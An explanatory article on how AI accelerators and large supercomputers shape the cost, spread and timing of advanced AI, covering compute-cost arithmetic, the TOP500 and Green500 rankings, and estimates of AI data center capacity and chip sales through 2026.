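# How AI chips and large supercomputers affect the cost, spread and timing of advanced AI

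## What an AI accelerator does and how the cost of compute is counted

An AI accelerator is a computer chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. The most common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American firms Nvidia and AMD sell, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs mainly for its own data centers. Companies that build large AI systems run tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. The chips improve each year, which may make capable AI cheaper, make it available to more people, or lead to more powerful systems sooner. Estimating the size of these effects requires a few units and one calculation.

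### Neural networks as matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer is mostly a large table, or matrix, of numbers called parameters. A layer's input is a list of numbers. To get one output, the computer multiplies each number in the list by a matching parameter and adds up the products. Getting all the outputs means multiplying the list by the whole matrix, and handling many inputs together means multiplying one matrix by another. In a language model, each input list represents a token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

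A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. Training a model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. Recent frontier models took about that much, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

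Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all of this arithmetic but a smaller share of the running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) analyzed one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, as it trained on Nvidia's V100 chips. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but took only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of operations, such as rescaling the numbers between steps, took the remaining 39% because they do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. The exact split is specific to the chips and software of 2020, but it is still true that a chip that only multiplies faster will speed up only part of the work.

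### How an accelerator differs from a general processor

The main processor of an ordinary computer has relatively few cores, each good at long and varied sequences of instructions. Matrix multiplication needs little of this versatility, and most of the products do not depend on one another, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. In a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Frye contrasted an AMD server processor, which runs two threads (streams of instructions) per core, with Nvidia's H100, which runs over 16,000 in parallel. The AMD processor used about 1 watt per thread and the H100 about 0.05 watts, though these figures only illustrate the difference in design and do not measure efficiency on real work.

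A GPU also contains circuits that only multiply small matrices. Nvidia calls them tensor cores, and *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which presents a simulator of language-model hardware, describes them as located beside the general-purpose cores in each of the GPU's processing blocks. Tensor cores provide most of the GPU's speed, especially at low precision. Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A number with fewer bits is less exact, but it takes less memory to store and less circuitry to multiply. Epoch AI notes in its hardware database that AI developers have moved to lower precision over time. Chip designers have followed with faster low-precision units.

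The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 and which has become the usual yardstick for the others, has these peak speeds:

| Bits per number | Circuits | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | general-purpose | 34 |
| 64 | tensor cores | 67 |
| 32 | general-purpose | 67 |
| 16 | tensor cores | 989 |
| 8 | tensor cores | 1,979 |

The figures come from Nvidia's specifications, but those for 16 and 8 bits are halved here. Nvidia's published numbers for these precisions apply only when the data contain zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip half the multiplications. In *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) advise halving them for ordinary work. Even then, the chip is about fifteen times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so comparing two machines means little without knowing the precision.

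Arithmetic units need numbers to work on, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips right next to the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it and can read it at 3.35 terabytes per second, a rate called memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 this memory made up 63% of the component cost of the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design.

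Large models also do not fit in the memory of a single chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, the entire memory of 25 H100s. The chips must then exchange intermediate results many times a second. Nvidia's own link between GPUs moves 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times the rate of the standard connection inside a server.

### Training and inference

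Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters, and inference runs the finished model. A developer pays for training before there is anything to sell. Besides the final training run, it pays for the computing used in failed attempts, small-scale experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky reports that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

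Inference takes little compute per use but a lot in total. A typical chatbot reply takes on the order of 10^14 FLOP by Ostrovsky's figure, so a trillion replies need as much arithmetic as one frontier training run. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each asked for twenty replies a week, they would reach a trillion in under a year. AI agents use more compute per task because they read and write far more text. Hardware cost therefore affects both the price of creating a model and the number of copies that anyone can afford to run.

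Training a model and running it also strain different parts of the chip. In training, the chip reads a parameter from memory once and applies it to many tokens. When the model writes a reply, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must read every parameter again for each one. A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits fits on a single H100, which takes 18 milliseconds to read the model's 60 gigabytes and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with faster units but the same memory would generate text no faster.

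The remedy is batching, in which the chip generates tokens for many users at once so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Austin and colleagues calculate that an H100 needs a batch of about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Batches that large are hard to assemble because each user's conversation needs its own working memory. In *All About Transformer Inference*, Austin and colleagues calculate the memory needed for Llama 2 13B, a model that Meta released in 2023. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes and the parameters take up 26, which leaves room on an H100 for eight conversations. Later models store each conversation's working memory far more compactly, partly because of this limit.

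### Measures of computing

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It varies a good deal between tasks, chips and software. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports 48% utilization for the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Ivanov and colleagues cite 30% for Megatron, a well-tuned system from 2019.

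To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed (or 16-bit speed, if it has no 8-bit mode) by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same total may perform quite differently at inference.

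Price-performance is a chip's peak speed per dollar of its price, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 typically cost $26,000 in 2025, which gives about 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, but Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit, so Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer.

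Energy efficiency is computing per unit of energy. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, which works out to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, because the other server parts, the network, the cooling and the power conversion also need electricity. The whole site is therefore about half as efficient as the chip alone.

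### What a dollar of chip buys

Price-performance concerns speed. To learn what a training run costs, one has to turn speed into an amount of work:

compute per dollar = (peak speed × utilization × lifetime) ÷ total cost

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If it runs at 40% utilization for four years, or about 126 million seconds, it performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. At a cost of $26,000 per chip, that is 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore uses up about $52 million of chips, equivalent to the entire working lives of 2,000 H100s.

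Electricity costs much less than the chip itself. At 1.4 kilowatts, including data center overhead, the chip uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours in four years. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $3,400, or 13% of the purchase price. Seven cents is a fairly low rate. EUCI, a training company for the power industry, reported an average of about 9 cents for US industrial customers in early 2026, which would raise the bill to $4,400. Even at 20 cents, it would stay under $10,000. This calculation does not account for limits on supply, and a data center may struggle to obtain enough power at any price.

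The chip's lifetime is the least certain input. Chips do not seem to wear out much sooner than four years. Cottier and colleagues note that the BLOOM cluster of 384 GPUs had one or two failures a week, which would imply an average life of 3.7 years even if no failed chip could be repaired. Obsolescence matters more. They assume that a chip loses 28% of its value each year as better ones appear, and at that rate an H100 would be worth a little over a quarter of its price after four years. Treating it as worthless by then therefore somewhat overstates the cost of compute, while assuming that it works at 40% utilization through every hour of those years understates the cost, probably by more.

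The largest omission is everything around the chip, since the $26,000 covers only the GPU and not the server, network, building or staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that, on average across 41 frontier models up to 2023, accelerators made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run. The rest of the server made up 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Their method roughly doubles the price of a bare GPU to estimate its price in a working cluster, which would raise the example from $52 million to about $105 million. That figure still excludes the building and the researchers, whose pay, including shares, was 29% to 49% of total development cost for the four models the team studied in detail.

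Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. The example above comes to 84 cents per chip-hour, including electricity. That figure is best treated as a minimum, which is useful for comparing chips but too low to use as a budget.

A developer also has to buy whole chips, even though a training run uses up only part of their working life. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, which cost about $760 million and still have most of that life left afterwards. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire and that the final training run used up $40 million of its value.

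### Cost, spread and timing

Cheaper computing does not translate directly into any one outcome for AI, and much confusion comes from treating three different outcomes as one.

Cost here means the cost of obtaining a given ability, such as writing code as well as last year's best model. It depends on the price of each operation, which the formula gives, and on how many operations the ability requires. That number falls as algorithmic efficiency improves, which can happen even if chips do not get better.

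Spread concerns who can run a model of that ability, which may depend more on the minimum amount of hardware they must buy than on the price of each operation. Someone who downloads the 30-billion-parameter model described above needs one H100 and a server, while the developer of a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips in one network. A lower price per FLOP helps both, but it does not by itself put frontier development within reach of someone with a single H100, and it does not help buyers who cannot obtain the chips at all.

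Timing here means the date when someone can first afford a more powerful system. Such a system might need ten times the computing of today's largest training run. If spending stayed fixed and price-performance kept rising by 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025, the wait would be nearly six years. A company willing to spend ten times as much would not have to wait for better chips if it could get enough current ones. Developers have tended to spend more rather than wait. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, even as each dollar bought steadily more computing.

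## What the TOP500 and Green500 rankings show

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners choose to submit a test result. It is the longest continuous record of how fast large computers run, and a small group of computer scientists has published it every June and November since 1993. Governments bought most of the leading machines for science or weapons research. The ranking's usefulness as evidence about AI depends on what the test measures and which machines are entered.

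### The three tests

The ranking test is High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which the computer solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, storing every number at 64-bit precision. The score is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, about (2/3)*n*³, divided by the running time. Scores are given in gigaflop/s (10^9 FLOP per second), teraflop/s (10^12), petaflop/s (10^15) or exaflop/s (10^18).

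Owners choose the number of equations, *n*, and they usually make the problem nearly fill the machine's memory, because a larger problem gives the chips more arithmetic to do on each number they fetch. LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the list, solved about 37.6 million equations, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* by TOP500 co-founder Dongarra (2026). The coefficients alone take up 11 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. The run needs 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which takes about four and a half hours at the speed LineShine achieved.

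HPL and AI workloads both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, but they differ mainly in precision. Scientists often need 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over the millions of steps of a physical simulation, while neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer.

A second test, HPL-MxP, lets the computer use low precision for most of the work. The machine solves the equations roughly, then repeatedly measures the error and corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. The score is still calculated from the number of operations the ordinary method needs, so the ratio of a machine's two scores shows how much it gains from lower precision.

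The third test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves equations in which nearly every coefficient is zero. Such equations arise in simulations of heat or airflow, where each point depends only on its neighbors. The chips do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so memory and network speed limit the score, and LineShine's HPCG score is only 1% of its HPL score. Inference for a single user also depends on memory speed, but HPCG scores don't predict tokens per second well because the test uses 64-bit numbers and scattered memory access.

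TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives these scores for June 2026. The last machine belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank.

| System | Main chips | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gain from low precision | HPCG (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | LX2 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× | 22.00 |
| El Capitan, US | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× | 17.41 |
| Frontier, US | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× | 14.05 |
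| Aurora, US | Intel GPU Max | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× | 5.61 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9× | not submitted |
| CHIE-4, Japan | Nvidia B200 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4× | 3.76 |

The rankings change a good deal depending on the benchmark. LineShine drops from first on HPL to fourth on HPL-MxP, while CHIE-4 rises from 21st to seventh.

### Growth since 1993

The first TOP500 leader, in June 1993, was a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with 59.7 gigaflop/s. LineShine is 37 million times as fast, an average growth of 70% a year for 33 years. Most of the gain came from faster processors. The number of processors rose 44-fold, from 1,024 in the CM-5 to about 45,000 in LineShine, while the speed of each processor rose more than 800,000-fold. A single H100 would probably score about 44 teraflop/s on HPL, more than the Earth Simulator did, the Japanese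 machine that led the list in 2003.

The speed of the leader jumps whenever a government finishes a large machine, so the combined score of all 500 systems is a steadier guide:

| Period | Total at start | Total at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2003 | 1.2 teraflop/s | 375 teraflop/s | 78% |
| June 2003 to June 2013 | 375 teraflop/s | 223 petaflop/s | 89% |
| June 2013 to June 2023 | 223 petaflop/s | 5.24 exaflop/s | 37% |
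| June 2023 to November 2026 | 5.24 exaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 47% |

The combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers grew by about 65% a year over the whole period, but growth has been slower since around 2013. The total rose 19-fold in the five years before June 2013 and 5.5-fold in the next five. Growth has picked up somewhat since 2023, but four supercomputers (El Capitan, LineShine, Aurora and JUPITER) account for two fifths of the increase.

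Electric power probably explains part of the slowdown. Roadrunner, the leader in June 2008, drew about 2.3 megawatts, and Tianhe-2, the leader in June 2013, drew nearly 18. During those years, owners added speed by buying much bigger machines as well as better chips. Since 2013 the leader's power has only a little more than doubled, to LineShine's 42 megawatts, and nearly all of the extra speed has had to come from efficiency.

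### Accelerators, and a leader without them

Accelerators reached the top of the TOP500 in 2008 with Roadrunner, the first machine to pass one petaflop/s. It paired ordinary processors with a version of the Cell chip from Sony's PlayStation 3. China's Tianhe-1A became the first leader to use Nvidia GPUs in November 2010. A year later, 39 of the 500 systems had accelerators. The number was 255 in November 2025 and 291, or 58%, in November 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

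Supercomputer centers adopted these chips for the same reasons as AI developers, so science and AI could share hardware for most of the 2010s. Summit, the American supercomputer that led the TOP500 in 2018, used Nvidia's V100, the chip on which Ivanov and colleagues timed BERT.

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, is an exception. Its designers could not buy American GPUs under US export rules, so they put matrix circuits inside the main processor. Each LX2 processor has 304 cores on two pieces of silicon, and every core has its own matrix unit. Cozma (2026) notes in *TOP500 at ISC’26* that the silicon has 320 cores, of which 16 are switched off. Chipmakers commonly do this so that a chip with a few faulty cores is still usable. The processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in its package and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside it.

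In Dongarra's figures, an LX2's peak speed is close to an H100's at 64 bits but far below it at 16 bits. The LX2 draws 690 watts, about as much as an H100, and peaks at 60 teraflop/s at 64 bits and 241 teraflop/s at 16 bits. Moving from 64 to 16 bits makes it four times faster, compared with about fifteen times for the H100, which explains why LineShine gains so little on HPL-MxP.

Nobody has publicly confirmed who makes the LX2. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026) reports that analysts at Jon Peddie Research attribute it to Huawei and that the factory producing it is unknown. LineShine scientists use the machine for AI, and one group ran an AI model of the atmosphere with a one-kilometer grid on 20,000 of its roughly 22,700 nodes (a node holds two processors). Dongarra describes the design as a possible direction for machines that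 mix simulation with AI. LineShine's 16-bit speed matters more than its rank for training large language models.

### Energy efficiency in the Green500

The Green500 takes the same machines and ranks them by HPL speed per watt. It began as a separate list in 2007, and its leaders have improved as follows:

| Edition | Leader | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Blue Gene/P, UK | 0.36 |
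| June 2012 | Blue Gene/Q, US | 2.1 |
| June 2017 | TSUBAME3.0, Japan | 14.1 |
| June 2022 | Frontier test system, US | 62.7 |
| June 2024 | JEDI, Germany | 72.7 |
| June 2026 | KAIROS, France | 73.3 |

Energy efficiency grew by 35% to 47% a year until 2022 and by about 4% a year from then to June 2026. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, led both the June 2026 Green500 and the previous edition with the same hardware. The ten most efficient machines in June 2026 all used Nvidia's H100 or GH200 or AMD's MI300A, chips that reached the market in 2022 and 2023.

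Accelerators introduced after 2022 do far more low-precision arithmetic per watt than earlier ones. The Green500 doesn't show this gain because it measures only 64-bit arithmetic, to which chip designers have largely stopped devoting chip area. Its flat line since 2022 is therefore good evidence about scientific computing, but not about how much electricity a given amount of AI needs.

Size also affects a system's Green500 ranking. KAIROS is a small machine, 446th on the TOP500 in June 2026. JUPITER has the same architecture but achieves about 63 gigaflops per watt on its HPL run, 14% less than KAIROS, because efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows. El Capitan achieves 61 gigaflops per watt and LineShine 52. A large AI data center should likewise be somewhat less efficient than a few racks of the same chips.

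### The November 2026 list

TOP500 (2026) announced its latest list on November 16, with the top ten unchanged since June. Only 27 systems, or 5.4% of the list, were new, the smallest share in its history. A year earlier there had been 45, which The Next Platform (2025) already considered low enough to need explaining.

The total rose 4.4% in six months, from 18.74 to 19.57 exaflop/s. At that pace, annual growth would be about 9%, far below any rate in the table of decades. But six months is a short period, and the total had grown 25% in the previous six. Over the full year to November 2026, it grew 31%. LineShine supplied nearly half of that increase, and without it growth would have been about 16%.

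The list also changed somewhat further down. ServerNews reports that the score needed to enter the list rose 7.3% to 2.857 petaflop/s, and the score needed for the top 50 rose 12%. The fastest newcomer, a South Korean machine named Hangang, entered at number 12 with 342.6 petaflop/s. It runs on Nvidia's GH200, which was by then three years old. Another newcomer, a China Telecom cloud system, combines Hygon processors with MetaX accelerators, both from Chinese firms.

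### Missing machines

The TOP500 has never included every large supercomputer, and China's missing systems are the clearest example. Tom's Hardware reports that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the US imposed trade restrictions on several Chinese supercomputing organizations. Outsiders learned of two machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from scientific papers that competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for work on supercomputers. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China had 18 systems on the November 2026 list and the United States had 163, but those numbers partly reflect decisions about disclosure. For the same reason, LineShine's first appearance on the list in June does not show that China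 built its first exascale machine in 2026.

Some American machines are missing too. The Next Platform notes that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois also declines to take part.

Some AI companies do appear in the TOP500. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system of H100s, holds seventh place, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* lists Nvidia, SoftBank, the translation company DeepL and the cloud provider Nebius among the firms with AI-related entries. But Eagle's score has not changed since late 2023, and Microsoft has built much larger clusters in that time. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* points out that the June 2025 list had no results for the machines that xAI and OpenAI use.

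A company has little reason to enter the rankings. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. Epoch AI estimates $2 per chip-hour for Grok 4. At that rate, an hour on 100,000 H100s is worth $200,000, and a good HPL score takes many trial runs. The company would also reveal to competitors how large and well tuned its cluster is.

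### How an AI cluster would rank

The rankings give a distorted picture because they leave out these clusters. xAI's first data center in Memphis, for example, had about 100,000 H100s in 2024. Each chip peaks at 67 teraflop/s at 64 bits, so 100,000 of them peak at 6.7 exaflop/s, roughly three times LineShine's measured score.

That comparison overstates the cluster's performance, because no machine reaches its peak on HPL. LineShine reached 80% of its peak, El Capitan 64% and Eagle 66%. If the cluster matched Eagle's percentage, it would score about 4.4 exaflop/s, twice as much as LineShine. A network of this size might well perform worse than Eagle's, but the cluster's score would have to fall by about half from there before LineShine scored higher.

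The difference is much larger at the 16-bit precision that AI uses, where the cluster peaks at 99 exaflop/s and LineShine at about 11. The gap in measured performance appears smaller but still wide. Judging by its core count, JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, whose GPUs belong to the same generation as the H100. Its HPL-MxP score works out to 340 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would reach 34 exaflop/s, about four times LineShine's score and twice El Capitan's.

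LineShine's peak speed equals that of about 41,000 H100s at 64-bit precision, but only 11,000 at 16-bit precision. Anyone who uses a TOP500 machine as a yardstick for AI, or for the human brain, has to decide which precision applies.

This example is becoming out of date, because it relies on the H100's strong 64-bit circuits and Nvidia's newer chips are weaker at 64-bit arithmetic. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has roughly 4,000 of the newer B200 chips. Each contributes about 33 teraflop/s to its HPL score, compared with 42 for each GH200 in JUPITER, yet a B200 does more than twice as much as a GH200 on HPL-MxP. Nvidia went further with the B300, whose listed 64-bit speed is only about 1.3 teraflop/s. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would peak at 0.13 exaflop/s on 64-bit arithmetic, slightly below what CHIE-4 scored with a twenty-fifth as many chips. It would rank below CHIE-4 on the TOP500 and use far more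 power, although it would train a language model faster than any machine on the list.

An AI cluster's HPL score can therefore fall even as the cluster becomes more useful for AI. More entries from AI companies would make the TOP500 more complete, but it still would not be a ranking of AI computing. HPL-MxP would be a better measure because it uses low precision, and CHIE-4's position in that ranking is closer to its real standing. However, HPL-MxP still requires a final answer with 64-bit accuracy and does not involve a neural network.

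### Why so few systems are new

The list's organizers attribute the low turnover to AI. Citing the trade publication Network World, 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports their explanation that new hardware is increasingly going into large AI clusters and that growth has moved from "capability" systems to "capacity" systems. Capability systems are built to run one problem too large for any smaller machine, while capacity systems are built to run many jobs. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, also links the shortage of newcomers to AI data centers absorbing new hardware.

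The explanation fits the relative size of the two markets. Roughly 440,000 H100s running at Eagle's efficiency would match the combined HPL score of all 500 systems, while 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The two figures use different numerical precisions, but the second is more than 30 times the first, which leaves room for a lot of error.

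It is harder to tell how AI demand lowers the number of entries. Supercomputer centers may be losing chips to AI companies, or they may be keeping old machines longer because new ones offer so little extra 64-bit speed. Some may also have bought AI systems and not run HPL on them. The turnover figure looks the same in each case, so the list alone cannot show which is happening. The difference matters because a center that cannot get chips has less computing than it wanted, whereas one that skips the test has lost nothing.

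### What the list is still good for

The TOP500 remains the best long record of computing speed because its organizers have used the same test for 33 years. Forecasters have no better source for how fast the largest machines improved between 1993 and 2013. Since then, the list has represented publicly funded scientific computing fairly well but has increasingly underestimated the computing used for AI. Applying its recent growth rate to AI would make powerful systems seem further off than the actual supply of chips implies.

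The TOP500 scores are also measured, whereas most figures in the field are peak speeds from specification sheets. Aurora achieves only 51% of its peak speed on the HPL benchmark and JUPITER achieves 82%, so one machine can be more than 50% faster than another with the same peak, even on a task that suits both.

The list can also show what a country is able to build. LineShine is strong evidence that China can design processors with competitive 64-bit speed and connect tens of thousands of them, whatever its position in AI chips. Public laboratories and universities own many of the machines, so the rankings give some idea of the hardware available to researchers outside the large companies. The rankings don't include prices, so they cannot show whether that hardware is getting cheaper.

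## Counts of AI data centers and chips sold

The companies that stay out of the TOP500 rarely publish how many AI chips they run, so researchers estimate the numbers. Some examine individual data centers through satellite images and building permits, and others work from chipmakers' sales. Examining sites can show how large one machine is and often who uses it, but it misses undiscovered sites. Sales figures cover nearly the whole market but don't show where each chip went or whether anyone has switched it on. Most public figures of both kinds come from Epoch AI, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

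### Measuring a data center from outside

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside, on the roof or around the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation as other features that distinguish these buildings from warehouses. Epoch AI's staff learn of most sites from news reports and company announcements, but they find others by chance. For example, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio.

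The staff also use a site's cooling equipment to estimate its IT power, the electrical capacity available to the servers and network. They count the cooling units, measure their fans, and apply a statistical relationship derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. The water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to almost the same figure. But the method can produce large errors. It gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for the building's size, because the staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

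Owners usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the power each supplies. Epoch AI's staff compare sources when there are several. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts of IT power probably has between about 700 and 1,400.

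Converting a site's power into H100-equivalents also requires knowing which chips it uses. A few owners disclose this, as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) has done for its two Colossus sites in Memphis. For most other sites, the staff assume that the owner installed whatever chips it was buying about three months earlier. They then divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

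In March 2026 the sites on the list held 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated that this was 26% of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. By December 3, after adding more sites, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the capacity in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its staff look for the largest sites first and mostly in the United States, so the missing capacity is probably in smaller data centers and in other countries.

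### Counting chips from sales

Chipmakers do not consistently report how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from company revenue, typical prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, because Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware and has disclosed total shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell generations. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable, because few analysts cover those chips.

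The totals include chips that buyers have received but not yet installed, and installation can take weeks or months. They also include chips that owners have since retired, but this matters little because sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is less than two years old. Smuggling affects the accuracy of the data on where chips are located more than the accuracy of the total. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's stock, had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, but the sales data list those chips in other countries.

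### AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems that owners put into operation between January 2019 and February 2025. They searched company announcements, the TOP500 and records of which machines had trained well-known models. To qualify, a system had to occupy one campus, use chips suited to training, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI machine at the time. The team then fitted trends to the 57 systems that had ranked in the world's top ten when they first ran:

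| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit performance | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Peak performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× |

Performance therefore doubled about every nine months, while cost and power doubled about every year. In 2019 the leading system was the US government's Summit, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, the first of the two Memphis sites, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth $7 billion. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts of power and had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

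Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The public sector's share fell below 20%, although the performance of its leading machines still grew 1.9-fold a year. In 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total and China had 15%.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the shares are broadly representative. The company share may well be too low, because governments and universities usually announce their machines while Google, for example, says little about where it installs its TPUs. Customs records and Chinese production data give the national shares some support. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them and reports that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

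If the trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Its speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s would match about 20 million H100s, roughly the combined speed of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues expected that developers could probably get the money and chips. They thought power was the most likely obstacle, since 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and suggested that developers might spread a training run over several sites instead.

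### The largest sites since 2024

Later analyses track only the largest data center at any given time. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in Ohio. In September Epoch AI found that the highest IT power at any one site had doubled every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year, rising from 237 megawatts to 946.

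These rates are faster than those of Pilz and colleagues, but they are weak evidence that growth has sped up. The computing trend rests on about ten record-setting dates and the power trend on six. When Epoch AI randomly varied each site's size and opening date within the likely error, the computing trend ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which includes the earlier rate of 2.5-fold, and the power trend ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold. The definitions also differ, since Epoch AI's data center list treats buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site, even if no network joins them, while Pilz and colleagues required a single campus.

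At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the five largest sites:

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

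Ranking data centers by power can give a different order than ranking them by computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon filled it with Trainium2 chips, which do fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's latest chips.

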